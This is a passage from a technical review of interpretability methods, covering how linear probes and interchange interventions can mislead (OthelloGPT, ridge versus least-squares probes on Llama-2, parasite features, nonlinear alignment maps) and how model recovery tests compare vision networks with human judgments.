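So changing the labels turned an essentially nonlinear representation into a linear one, although the network was the same. The conclusion that the network uses the board hardly changed. Nanda and colleagues steered the network by adding a single vector at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position, against 0.12 for Li and colleagues' method and 2.72 with no intervention. In hindsight, we should expect both methods to work, because whose turn it is is already settled at any point in a game. If it is black's turn, changing a white stone to black is the same as changing "yours" to "mine". The interventions could therefore show that the network used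 the board, but not which labels matched the network's own format. Better evidence on that came from the network's attention heads, the parts that collect information from earlier positions in a sequence. Some attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a network that computes gravity, with a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity Newton's law uses. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. That seems too pessimistic for the Othello network, because its attention heads give us a reason, independent of the probe, to prefer one set of labels. But the example does show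 that a linear probe's failure is a finding about one way of labelling the data.

Their untrained baseline is less trustworthy than the rest of their results. A linear probe on a random network scored 34–37%, but guessing the most common state of each square at each stage of the game would score 62%. Li and colleagues' probes reached about 73% on an untrained network, so the 34–37% figure probably understates how well a probe can do on random features.

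The network may not always need its representation of the board to predict legal moves. Towards the end of a game, the correct legal moves often emerge at an earlier layer than the complete board, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network computes them in a simpler way. Changing the board representation at that stage still changes the predicted moves, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the change. A network can therefore depend on a representation while also having another way to reach the same answer.

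*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) deleted the two directions that a probe used for each square. The accuracy of a newly trained linear probe then fell from 99.4% to 33%, so the fifth layer seems to hold no second linear copy of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on several versions of the game at once and found that probe directions learned from one version could steer the board in another nearly as well as that version's own directions, even when the two sets were only moderately similar. Successful steering therefore leaves some doubt about the exact direction the network uses.

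### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

Steering with a probe's weights assumes the direction that best predicts a property is close to the one the network uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains why this assumption can fail badly for ordinary least squares, which fits a linear probe by minimising squared error with no penalty on large weights.

Begin by subtracting the averages from the activations and from the property. Then describe each set of activations by its coordinates along the layer's principal components, which are uncorrelated across the data. For one of these directions, let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j, let fⱼ be the value of the property, and let w be the weight the probe gives to that direction. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, fitting the whole probe splits into a separate problem for each direction, which is to minimise

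Σ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing both sides by the number of examples, n, then gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Without a penalty, λ is zero and the weight is the covariance between the coordinate and the property divided by the variance of the coordinate.

Now take a direction that has nothing to do with the property. In a finite sample, its covariance with the property will not be exactly zero. If the coordinate has standard deviation σᵥ and the property has standard deviation σ_f, chance alone typically produces a covariance of about σᵥσ_f/√n. Dividing by the variance, σᵥ², gives a weight of about

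σ_f / (σᵥ√n)

which grows without limit as σᵥ shrinks. The fainter the direction, the more weight the probe gives it. With a penalty, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, so the weight of a faint direction shrinks towards zero instead.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples, the property has a standard deviation of 1, and λ is 10,000, so λ/n is 1.25. The layer has one direction that the network uses and a faint one that it doesn't.

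| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Faint | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, the probe points 77 degrees away from the direction the network uses. Its predictions are only slightly less accurate, because the faint coordinate is usually only about 0.01, and multiplying it by 1.1 barely changes the total. But an interchange, which copies the coordinate along the probe's direction from one input to another, moves the activations only about 5% of the way along the direction the network uses. With the penalty, the probe points almost exactly along that direction, and the interchange moves the activations nearly the whole way.

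More data reduces covariance that arises by chance, but it does not help if a faint direction carries a real trace of the property and the network never uses that trace. Least squares inflates the trace just as much as it inflates chance covariance. Because the trace also occurs in new data, relying on it will improve the probe's score on a held-out test.

A larger penalty λ is not always better, because as λ grows, the probe's weights become proportional to the covariances alone. The probe then gives more weight to any high-variance direction that correlates with the property, whether or not the network uses it.

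### Beliefs and birth years

Emneby and colleagues tested this argument on two networks. The first is a small transformer that Shai and colleagues trained in 2024 on sequences from a simple random process. The process moves between three hidden states and produces one of three symbols at each step. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer must track how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. These three probabilities together are called a belief, and Shai and colleagues had found that the correct belief could be recovered from the network with linear probes. Emneby and colleagues fitted their probes to every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error. They then shifted the activations until the probe's output matched a different belief, and checked whether the network's predictions changed accordingly.

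The second network was Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and fitted probes to predict each person's true year of birth from the layer 8 activations at the end of the name. The next digit gives the decade, so they could calculate an average predicted decade from the model's probabilities for that digit. Each intervention took the activations for one person and replaced their component along one direction with the component from a second person. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the resulting predicted decade and the second person's actual decade.

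In both cases they fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties λ and kept the probe with the lowest intervention loss. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which learns its directions from the effects of interventions.

| Network and method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
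| Toy network, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy network, alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2, ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2, alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On Llama-2, the least-squares probe's intervention loss is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe nearly halves that loss and does almost as well as the direction found by alignment search, even though its weights were fitted only to predict birth years. Control is still far from complete, since the typical error (the square root of the loss) falls only from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with the ridge probe and 2.5 with alignment search.

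The alignment-search direction is the best one for steering, but it predicts birth years poorly. Its probe loss is 0.689, and since birth years were scaled to have a variance of 1, it accounts for only 31% of their variation. The least-squares probe accounts for 93% on the data used to fit it.

The least-squares intervention fails partly because it hardly changes the activations. They vary about 20 times less along the least-squares direction than along the alignment-search direction, so copying one person's value into another's is a tiny edit. The test is still fair, because if Llama-2 relied on this direction, it would have to respond to differences of that size, which are the only ones that normally occur there.

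The ridge probe makes little use of the layer's top principal component, which has a variance of about 25,600, so its success doesn't come just from relying on whatever varies most.

A held-out test would have revealed the problem on Llama-2 but not on the toy network. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the Llama-2 probes to 80% of the data, the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 on that part to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's barely changed (0.27 to 0.28). On the toy network, the least-squares probe's loss on held-out sequences was about eleven times lower than the ridge probe's (0.00043 against 0.0049), yet steering with it had almost no effect. The evidence that a probe can pass a held-out test and still point the wrong way therefore comes only from the toy network.

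In that network, however, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Variation that small may be only rounding error. Emneby and colleagues probed the network at its final LayerNorm, which subtracts the average activation from every unit. The activations then sum to zero, so the direction in which they all rise equally has no variance except from rounding. If this is the direction that holds the 91.5%, most of the probe's weight is a numerical artefact, and the angle of 89.8 degrees is weak evidence about the network.

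Removing the artefact would probably still leave the probe pointing mainly along directions that the network doesn't use. Each direction's weight is calculated separately, so the other weights would not change. Seven directions hold over 99.9% of the total weight, and when Emneby and colleagues confined alignment search to those seven, it found no combination that affected the output. The toy result would, however, depend less on the direction that dominates the published figures.

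*Pretty Linear Liars* is a workshop paper that tests one property in one language model. Its theory covers probes that predict a continuous quantity, while most probes in practice sort inputs into classes. The paper advises choosing λ by intervention, but it doesn't compare this with choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data, the method Gurnee and Tegmark had already used for the ridge probes behind their maps and timelines. If the two methods give much the same λ, researchers who follow ordinary good practice are already avoiding the problem, at least on models like Llama-2.

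### Counting squares

A state can also affect the output even when a probe can read little from it. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) describes a simple case. If one signal drives a second, and the second drives the response, a decoder with access to the second gains nothing from the first. It may give the first a weight of zero, though the first is a cause of the response.

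In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) report mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode and what the network uses. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count the black shapes in images containing one to ten of them. The network divides an image into patches and keeps a separate list of activations for each patch and for a summary token, which collects information from the patches and provides the answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count, and copied activations between pairs of images with different numbers of shapes.

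They took a square that looked the same in the image with two shapes and the image with one. In the middle layers, copying the square's activations from the first image into the second changed the network's answer from one to two, so those activations must have contained information about the rest of the image. Yet probes on such squares predicted the count poorly in these layers. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer. Similarly, probes on the summary token predicted the count with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token's activations changed the answer only in the final layers.

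The poor probe scores in the middle layers may be partly due to a lack of data. Huang and Chang trained each probe on about 750 examples of 768 numbers each. By Cover's formula, a linear probe can fit any labels with that few examples, so a low score on new images is weak evidence that the information isn't there in linear form. Interchange is limited in a different way, because it copies everything in the patch. In one image with three shapes, copying a rectangle's activations into a version that contained only the rectangle raised the answer to two, but never to three. Perhaps the patch carried some partial signal about other shapes instead of the count itself, in which case the probe and the intervention were measuring different things.

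It is easier to explain why some states that a probe can read have no effect on the answer. After the last step that passes information between patches, nothing in an object's patch can reach the answer, even if a probe can read it. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the network is still writing new information into the summary token, which would overwrite whatever they had copied there. They call this explanation preliminary. They tested 20 pairs of images on one network.

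*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with the strongest effect under intervention could distinguish two kinds of task only 54% of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5%. The direction's influence therefore does not depend on how well it identifies the task. It may still encode some other property that a suitable probe could read.

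### What a failed intervention shows

In layer 8 of Llama-2, the birth-year direction found by least squares had no effect on the model's answer, but another birth-year direction in the same layer did. If Emneby and colleagues had tried only the first direction, they could have wrongly concluded that the model does not use birth year at that layer.

A probe can also supply a bad direction because its labels don't match how the network represents the data. Linear probes could barely distinguish black from white in the Othello network, so their weights would have been a poor guide for steering it, even though the network uses the board to choose its moves. The researcher may also have intervened in the wrong place. In the counting network, changing the summary token has no effect in the middle layers but alters the answer in later ones.

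To conclude that the network doesn't use a property, a researcher needs to find that intervening on other directions also fails to affect the output, including directions sought specifically for their effect on it. However, a flexible search can find a direction that affects the output by a route the network doesn't normally use. It also helps to show that the same method can detect use when it exists. The evidence on phrase boundaries in BERT comes closest to meeting these requirements. Elazar and colleagues removed every direction from which a linear probe could predict the boundaries, and word prediction did not get worse. When they removed parts of speech in the same way, it got much worse. This is good evidence that BERT's output step doesn't need the boundaries to identify a word it has already been given, but it doesn't cover words that BERT has to predict.

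## Can intervention tests be fitted to anything?

An intervention test can contain a fitted model, such as the rotation in distributed alignment search. If that model is flexible enough, the test might succeed whatever the network does.

### Implementing an algorithm

Researchers who run these tests often want to know which algorithm a network implements. Causal abstraction is a theory of what that means. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if we can match parts of its internal state with the algorithm's variables, so that changing a matched part affects the output in the same way as changing the corresponding variable.

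Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as an answer to an old problem in philosophy. Early accounts held that a physical system performs a computation if we can map its states onto the states of a computational model so that the transitions correspond. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Causal abstraction also requires the match to hold when someone forces the system into a different state.

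Take the lamp network with two units, which carry a and b, and a fan that runs when the first unit is positive. Here are two algorithms it might implement:

- *Copy* sets v = a, and runs the fan when v is positive.
- *Compare* sets v = ab, which is −1 if the lamps differ, and runs the fan when vb is positive.

Since ab times b is a, both algorithms are right for every input, but their outputs can differ under interchange. Suppose both lamps are on in the base, and only the left lamp is on in the source. If we replace the base's v with the source's, *Copy* has v = 1 and runs the fan, while *Compare* has v = −1 and b = 1, so it stops the fan.

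To do the same to the network, we must decide which part of its state corresponds to v. An alignment map, φ, rewrites the activations as an equally long list of new coordinates, some of which we assign to v. The rotation in distributed alignment search is one example, but any one-to-one function works, because we can invert it after the swap to get the altered activations, h′.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output from h′ agrees with the algorithm's output after the matching swap. Researchers normally measure it on pairs they did not use to fit φ.

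### Fitting the map to two lamps

Let φ be a rotation through an angle θ, with the first new coordinate assigned to v. Write a and b for the lamps in the base, and A and B for the lamps in the source. After the swap, the first unit holds

A cos²θ + a sin²θ + (B − b) sinθ cosθ

Of the 16 combinations of base and source, the fan agrees with *Copy* on 10 at 60 degrees, 14 at 30 degrees, and all 16 at any angle below 22.5 degrees. A search that keeps adjusting φ to improve the match will therefore find that the first unit carries v.

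No rotation makes the fan agree with *Compare* on more than 10 combinations. A linear map that may also stretch and skew the axes does a little better. With φ(a, b) = (a + b, b), the first unit ends up holding A + B − b, which gives the output *Compare* predicts on 12 combinations. A nonlinear map gets all 16:

φ(a, b) = (ab, b)

Swapping the first coordinate gives (AB, b). To translate back, we multiply the first coordinate by the second, so the first unit holds ABb, which is exactly what *Compare* computes. (To make the map one-to-one for activations other than 1 and −1, we can multiply a by the sign of b instead of by b.)

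| Map allowed | Best accuracy for *Copy* | Best accuracy for *Compare* |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 100% | 62.5% |
| Any invertible linear map | 100% | 75% |
| Nonlinear map | 100% | 100% |

The map compares the lamps when it reads the state and undoes the comparison when it writes the state back. The network itself never compares them. Held-out data would not reveal this, because the map is right for every possible pair.

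### The any-algorithm theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar can happen in almost any network. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output, with no ties.
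- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm for that task, there is a φ that aligns the network with it perfectly. The interventions may only insert values that an input or an earlier intervention of the same kind would produce.

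The proof builds φ one layer at a time:

1. Only countably many activation lists occur at a layer, while there are uncountably many real numbers. We can therefore give each list new coordinates so distinctive that any one of them identifies the whole list. Each coordinate then determines the value of every variable in the algorithm so far.
2. We assign one coordinate to each variable at this layer and keep at least one spare.
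3. When we swap a variable's coordinate, the result usually mixes coordinates from two different inputs, so it matches no state that occurs normally. But the swapped coordinate still gives the source's value for the variable, and the spare one still identifies the base. Together they determine what the algorithm would output.
4. We are free to choose where φ⁻¹ sends this mixture, so we send it to activations from which the network produces that output. At least one such setting exists by assumption. Because networks are continuous, a small region around it works too, which leaves enough room to send every mixture to a different place.

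So φ is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The first step resembles the argument by Pimentel and colleagues that activations nearly always preserve all the information in a sentence. Pimentel co-wrote this paper too. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

Anderson's construction and this one both rely on a translation between two sets of states. Anderson could choose the rival theory's processes freely and had to match only behaviour. Here the network is fixed and open to intervention, but the map that defines the interventions can be chosen freely.

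### Trained and random networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps, starting with a version of the shapes-and-faces task in which the network judges whether two pairs of four-number lists are both matched or both mismatched. The networks had three layers of 16 units and were over 99% accurate. The linear maps could include rotations and reflections, and the nonlinear maps were small neural networks built to be reversible.

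With linear maps, accuracy for an algorithm that computes both equalities dropped substantially in the third layer. Earlier work had found the same pattern, which one could easily take to show where the network makes its comparisons. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

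The second task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. An eight-layer nonlinear map aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained, randomly initialized models of every size, reaching accuracies of up to 100%. The map did somewhat worse on the trained versions of the two smallest models, perhaps because their activations had bunched together and were harder to tell apart.

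| Network | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|
| Equality task, trained | Drops in the third layer | Near-perfect in all layers |
| Equality task, random | Lower, and rises with training | Over 80% |
| Names task, largest Pythia, trained | Close to perfect | Near-perfect |
| Names task, largest Pythia, random | Not close to perfect | Near-perfect |

The theorem does not cover these random networks, because they can't solve the task, but its proof suggests why the maps work anyway. The network's own answer matters only for states that occur normally. After a swap, the map can send the mixture to any activations that lead to the required answer, and even a random network has some activations that lead to "Juana" and others that lead to "Kristi". In such cases, the swaps succeed because the map has learned the task, even though the network hasn't.

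Nonlinear maps did fail on one other algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first list into a variable and does everything else at the end. Every kind of map scored about 50% on it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the nonlinear map to only 1,000 pairs, it scored over 99% on those pairs. With 1.28 million pairs, it scored no higher than 55%, even on the data used to fit it. According to the theorem, the lookup table exists, but it was too complicated for a map of that size. So a test with a nonlinear map can come out negative, though it is hard to predict for which algorithms.

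### Dormant pathways

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues reported in 2024 that intervening on a linear subspace can give a misleading result. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe such a subspace as a combination of two directions. The inputs differ along one direction, which has no effect on the output. The other affects the output but is dormant, meaning that the activations don't vary along it in normal use.

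Suppose the fan runs when a + 2z is positive, where a is 1 if the left lamp is on and 0 if it is off, and z is a unit that is 0 for every normal input. A third unit, c, copies a but has no outgoing connections. Let a rotation treat (c + z)/√2 as the coordinate that stores the left lamp's state. Swapping that coordinate from a source with the left lamp off into a base with it on changes c to 1/2 and z to −1/2. The unit a still holds 1, but a + 2z is now 0, so the fan stops, as it should if the coordinate stored the lamp's state. Interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, even though neither c nor z affects the fan on normal inputs.

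Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Atticus Geiger, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, replied that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating interventions. They also argued that an intervention isn't unfaithful just because it changes something that later layers ignore, which seems right. If a network stores the left lamp twice, as (a, a), and the next layer reads only the first copy, then swapping along the diagonal changes an ignored unit but produces exactly the state that the source would have produced. In the example with z, however, the swap drives a unit to a value it never normally takes. A researcher can look for that by comparing the altered activations with ordinary ones.

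### Making gender control the verb

That check helps less against what *Parasite Features* calls a parasite, which is a direction that steers the output but that the network uses for something else.

Imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Somewhere in its activations there is a direction, d, that separates masculine subjects from feminine ones, and another, s, that pushes the verb towards the plural. A linear map can read along d and write along s, so that after a swap

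s·h′ = s·h(base) + k(d·h(source) − d·h(base))

where the map sets k, the amount of amplification. For the trick to work, k must be large enough that swapping between genders carries the state across the boundary between "is" and "are", but small enough that swapping within a gender does not. Such a k exists when

gap / spread > (max + threshold) / (2 × margin)

The margin is how far every subject lies from the dividing line along d, and the spread is the largest difference within one gender. Along s, the threshold is the distance at which the verb is settled, the max is the largest distance of any state from zero, and the gap is the smallest distance between a state and the threshold. With a margin of 1, a spread of 0.2, a max of 2, a threshold of 1 and a gap of 0.5, any k between 1.5 and 2.5 works. The condition does not require the model to connect gender with number. Sutter and colleagues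 prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then fitted such a map to a Pythia model with a billion parameters, under which "The man next to the counter" leads to "is" and "The woman next to the counter" leads to "are". The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates. It had a strong effect in many layers on held-out sentences, while plain rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

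No researcher would propose that algorithm, so the false positive does no harm. Their other example is more worrying. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a published benchmark lists this "carry" as a variable a language model might plausibly compute. Rotations had failed to find it in Llama-3.1, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and interventions of this kind often had the predicted effect.

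Sutter and colleagues moved the activations to many points in the plane that the map had found. The activations for sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the model's answer changed along the other. When they did the same for subject-verb agreement, the activations for singular and plural subjects lay inside the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively. They could also use the carry direction to change sums by amounts other than ten, which makes it hard to believe that the map had found a step in the model's addition.

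### Which maps should count?

If we allow only linear maps, the test can reject some false hypotheses, as it does with *Compare*. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which researchers would like to test. A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, and a nonlinear map may find one that isn't there, which is the dilemma in the 2025 paper's title. The restriction also doesn't prevent dormant pathways and parasites, since neither needs a nonlinear map.

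Requiring the map to work on new inputs also gives limited protection, because the high scores on random networks were already measured on held-out pairs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* does report low accuracy when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The map had apparently learned something about particular names, much as a probe can memorise a tag for each word. New names are therefore a much better test than new sentences with the old names. But a map can generalise perfectly and still do the computation itself instead of finding it in the network, as φ(a, b) = (ab, b) does.

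Another proposal is to trade accuracy against the complexity of the map. Complexity separates trained networks from random ones. At the start of training, the largest Pythia model needed a nonlinear map with several layers. Later, maps with one or two layers were enough, and by the end a linear map came close. But to judge whether a single network implements an algorithm, we have to decide how much accuracy an extra layer is worth, which this comparison doesn't require. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide. They are inclined to favor the linear results, which follow the model's own performance over training, but admit that they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task. A penalty on complexity would also barely affect the carry parasite, whose map adds only a two-by-two table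 of weights to a rotation.

Geiger and colleagues warn that if we admit too many maps, we will also have to accept too many claims about what a system represents. They think we can best approach the question of which maps to admit through generalisation and prediction.

One of their examples shows why requiring a one-to-one map is not enough. A circuit with four inputs computes whether the first two match, and separately computes the final answer from all four at once. A one-to-one map translates this circuit into another that computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The translation gives the right result for every intervention, provided we define the interventions through the map.

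This suggests looking for predictions about interventions designed without the map. *Compare* cannot determine whether the fan should run without the right lamp. If we delete the right-lamp unit, the fan behaves as before, which is easy to explain if the network implements *Copy* but hard to explain if it implements *Compare*.

*Parasite Features* reports a test like this on the carry. Deleting the plane the map had found lowered Llama-3.1's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The plane may matter slightly more than a random one, but the model can evidently add almost as well without it. The paper acknowledges that later layers might compensate for the deletion, and that the model could still store a carry in some nonlinear form.

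## Is the best-fitting model of a mind or brain the right one?

Researchers can delete directions from a language model and check whether it still adds correctly, but they can rarely do anything like that to a person. Instead, people who study minds and brains usually fit several rival models to the same data, score each on held-out data, and favour the one that predicts best. Model recovery measures how often this procedure picks the right model. We generate artificial data from one of the rivals, fit all of them to those data, and check whether the one that generated the data predicts best. Then we repeat this for each of the others.

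### A coin and a favourite side

Suppose a bored participant answers a test by pressing a left or a right button without reading the questions. Here are two models of the presses:

- *Coin* says that each button has a probability of 50%.
- *Favourite* says that the participant has a favourite side and presses it 70% of the time. Its one adjustable parameter is which side that is.

If the more popular button gets k of 10 presses, the likelihoods are

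Coin: 0.5¹⁰  
Favourite: 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵏ

*Favourite* fits better than *Coin* when k is 7 or more, and worse when k is 5 or 6. *Favourite* therefore fits better in 34% of runs if *Coin* generated the data, and in 66% if *Favourite* did. We can put these results in a confusion table.

| Data generated by | *Coin* fits better | *Favourite* fits better |
|---|---|---|
| *Coin* | 66% | 34% |
| *Favourite* | 34% | 66% |

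The better fit therefore identifies the true model only two times in three. With 100 presses, the figures on the diagonal rise to 96% and 98%, so the problem here is a shortage of data. But the serial and parallel models of search make identical predictions, so every cell of their table would stay at 50% however many trials we ran.

Flexibility distorts the table in another way. A third model that allows any probability of pressing left will always fit at least as well as *Coin*, and the two will tie only when there are five presses on each side. On data that *Coin* generated, the flexible model will therefore fit better in 75% of runs. Testing on held-out data or penalizing extra parameters would reduce this advantage, and a confusion table can show whether they reduce it enough.

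In 2004, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues proposed a version of this test, called the parametric bootstrap, for two models and one set of real data. The researcher fits both models to the data and uses each fitted model to generate many artificial datasets. The researcher then fits both models to every artificial dataset and records how much better one fits than the other. This gives two distributions of differences, one for each model that generated the datasets, and the researcher compares the difference in the real data with both. If the distributions overlap heavily, the models mimic each other. To allow for uncertainty about the parameters, the researcher can also resample the real data and refit the models before generating each artificial dataset.

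Suppose our participant splits their presses 7 to 3. This result hardly discriminates between the two models, even though *Favourite* fits it about 2.3 times better, because *Favourite* would produce a 7–3 split in 28% of runs and *Coin* would produce one in 23%. A 9–1 split would discriminate between them, because *Favourite* produces it 12% of the time and *Coin* only 2%. Comparing these percentages supplies part of what Roberts and Pashler wanted to know about a good fit, which is roughly how likely it was under a rival theory.

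### The odd one out

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) applied model recovery to a popular way of comparing artificial networks with human vision. They used the THINGS dataset, in which people looked at three photographs of objects at a time and picked the odd one out. It contains 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 photographs.

In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues used these answers to score vision networks. For each network, they fitted a linear map that transforms the activations so that the similarities between photographs match people's judgments. Two quite different networks then tied for predicting people best. One had learned to match images with text and the other to sort images into categories. The tie made Avitan and Golan worry that the map was hiding differences between the networks.

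They started with 20 networks. For each, they recorded the activations of its last layer before the output and multiplied them by an adjustable table of weights, W. The similarity S of two photographs is the sum of the products of their transformed activations. The probability that photograph a is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are:

P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

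T controls how random the answers are. Suppose T is 1 and the similarities are 2 for cat and dog, 1 for dog and car, and 0 for cat and car. The formula then gives the car a probability of 67%, the cat 24% and the dog 9%.

For a layer with 1,024 units, W has over a million weights. To limit overfitting, the fit includes a penalty that pulls W towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which would scale all activations equally. A strong penalty therefore keeps the similarities close to those in the original network.

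Avitan and Golan fitted all 20 networks to 4.5 million human answers, then set T for each network so that its artificial answers would be about as variable as real ones. When 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets, a person's choice matched the most common answer among the others 67.8% of the time. Earlier recovery studies of networks had mostly used noiseless activations as the data. In one of these studies, Han, Poggio and Cheung found that linear regression identified most networks but not all.

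In each simulation, Avitan and Golan then treated one fitted network as the truth and drew artificial answers from it for new triplets. They fitted weights to these answers from scratch for all 20 networks, including the true one. The test triplets used photographs that were not in the training triplets. They ran 600 simulations at each of 18 dataset sizes, with each network serving as the truth 30 times per size.

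With a few thousand training triplets, the best-predicting network was the true one in fewer than 20% of simulations, compared with 5% expected from guessing. The rate was below 50% with 100,000 triplets, described as typical of a small experiment, and below 80% even with 4.2 million.

At the largest size, each round of testing used about 525,000 triplets, so random error in a network's score would be less than a tenth of a percentage point. The mistakes were also systematic. One network, a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 design, repeatedly had the best score on data from other networks. Four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second on average on data they had generated.

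### How the true model loses

A network can predict the data it generated less accurately than another network does. Its original weights would give the best possible predictions, but in the simulation they have to be estimated again from a limited number of noisy answers. Another network might come closer to the best predictions with the same amount of data.

Recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan gave every network the same number of weights. That number depends on the width of the layer, so they reduced each network to its top 500 principal components, which gave each a 500-by-500 table of weights.

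They then measured how much the fit to human judgments had changed each network's geometry, the pattern of distances between its activations for the 1,854 photographs. The shift is one minus the correlation between the distances before and after the fit. It was only 0.17 for the CLIP network that repeatedly fit best. It was between 0.52 and 0.62 for EfficientNet B7, NASNet Large and Inception-ResNet-V2, which often did not fit their own data best.

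In a regression across pairs of networks, the true network's lead over a rival tended to be smaller when the true network had shifted a lot, and larger when the rival had. The penalty is a plausible explanation. A network that had to change a lot to imitate people must make the same large change again to predict its own artificial answers, and is penalized for it, while a rival whose original geometry was already close to the human pattern needs only a small change.

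The true network's lead was also smaller when its transformed activations had a higher effective dimensionality, defined as

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. Ten equal variances give 10, while one large variance and nine tiny ones give a number close to 1. The CLIP network's transformed activations scored 16 and EfficientNet B7's scored 218. This finding is less secure than the one about shifts. When Avitan and Golan replaced effective dimensionality with another measure of dimension, the new measure had no significant effect, while the shifts still did. Both analyses also rest on only 20 networks, however many simulations each contributes.

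Fitting the networks to human data makes them more alike. The correlation between two networks' distances was typically between 0.2 and 0.5 before fitting and much higher afterwards. This also affects broader questions than which network is best. Avitan and Golan added 10 more networks and checked only whether the winner had the same type of training as the true network. It did in 73.7% of simulations, with three types to choose from. The winner had the right type of architecture (convolutional network or vision transformer) in 70.3%. A network's high score is therefore weak evidence about which type of network human vision resembles.

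### Prediction against identification

A less flexible map preserves more of the original differences between networks. The table shows accuracy on the human answers, averaged over the 20 networks. Guessing would score 33%.

| Map | Weights for 1,024 units | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.2% | 16.8 points |
| One weight per unit | 1,024 | 49.4% | 15.9 points |
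| 30 weighted sums | 30,720 | 55.7% | 8.2 points |
| Full table | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 8.9 points |

The vision transformer ViT-L/16 leads the CLIP network by 6 points without a map, but CLIP leads by 0.3 with the full table. The full table adds 14 points to the score of the worst network, Inception-ResNet-V2, and less than 6 to that of ViT-L/16.

When Avitan and Golan repeated their simulations with less flexible maps, they found that more flexible maps predicted people better but made the true network harder to identify. The last increase in flexibility in the table doesn't seem worthwhile even for prediction. For 16 of the 20 networks, the full table of weights predicted slightly worse than 30 weighted sums, despite having over 30 times as many weights for a layer of 1,024 units.

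Recovery was better with rigid maps, but Avitan and Golan always generated the data with the same kind of map they used to analyse it. The test without a map therefore used simulated people whose judgments followed a network's original similarities exactly. Real people may give some features more weight than any network does. If so, a test without a map could reliably favour the wrong network, because it would penalise the right one for having the right features in the wrong proportions. The simulations measure how well each method works when its own assumption about the map is true, but not which assumption is true of people.

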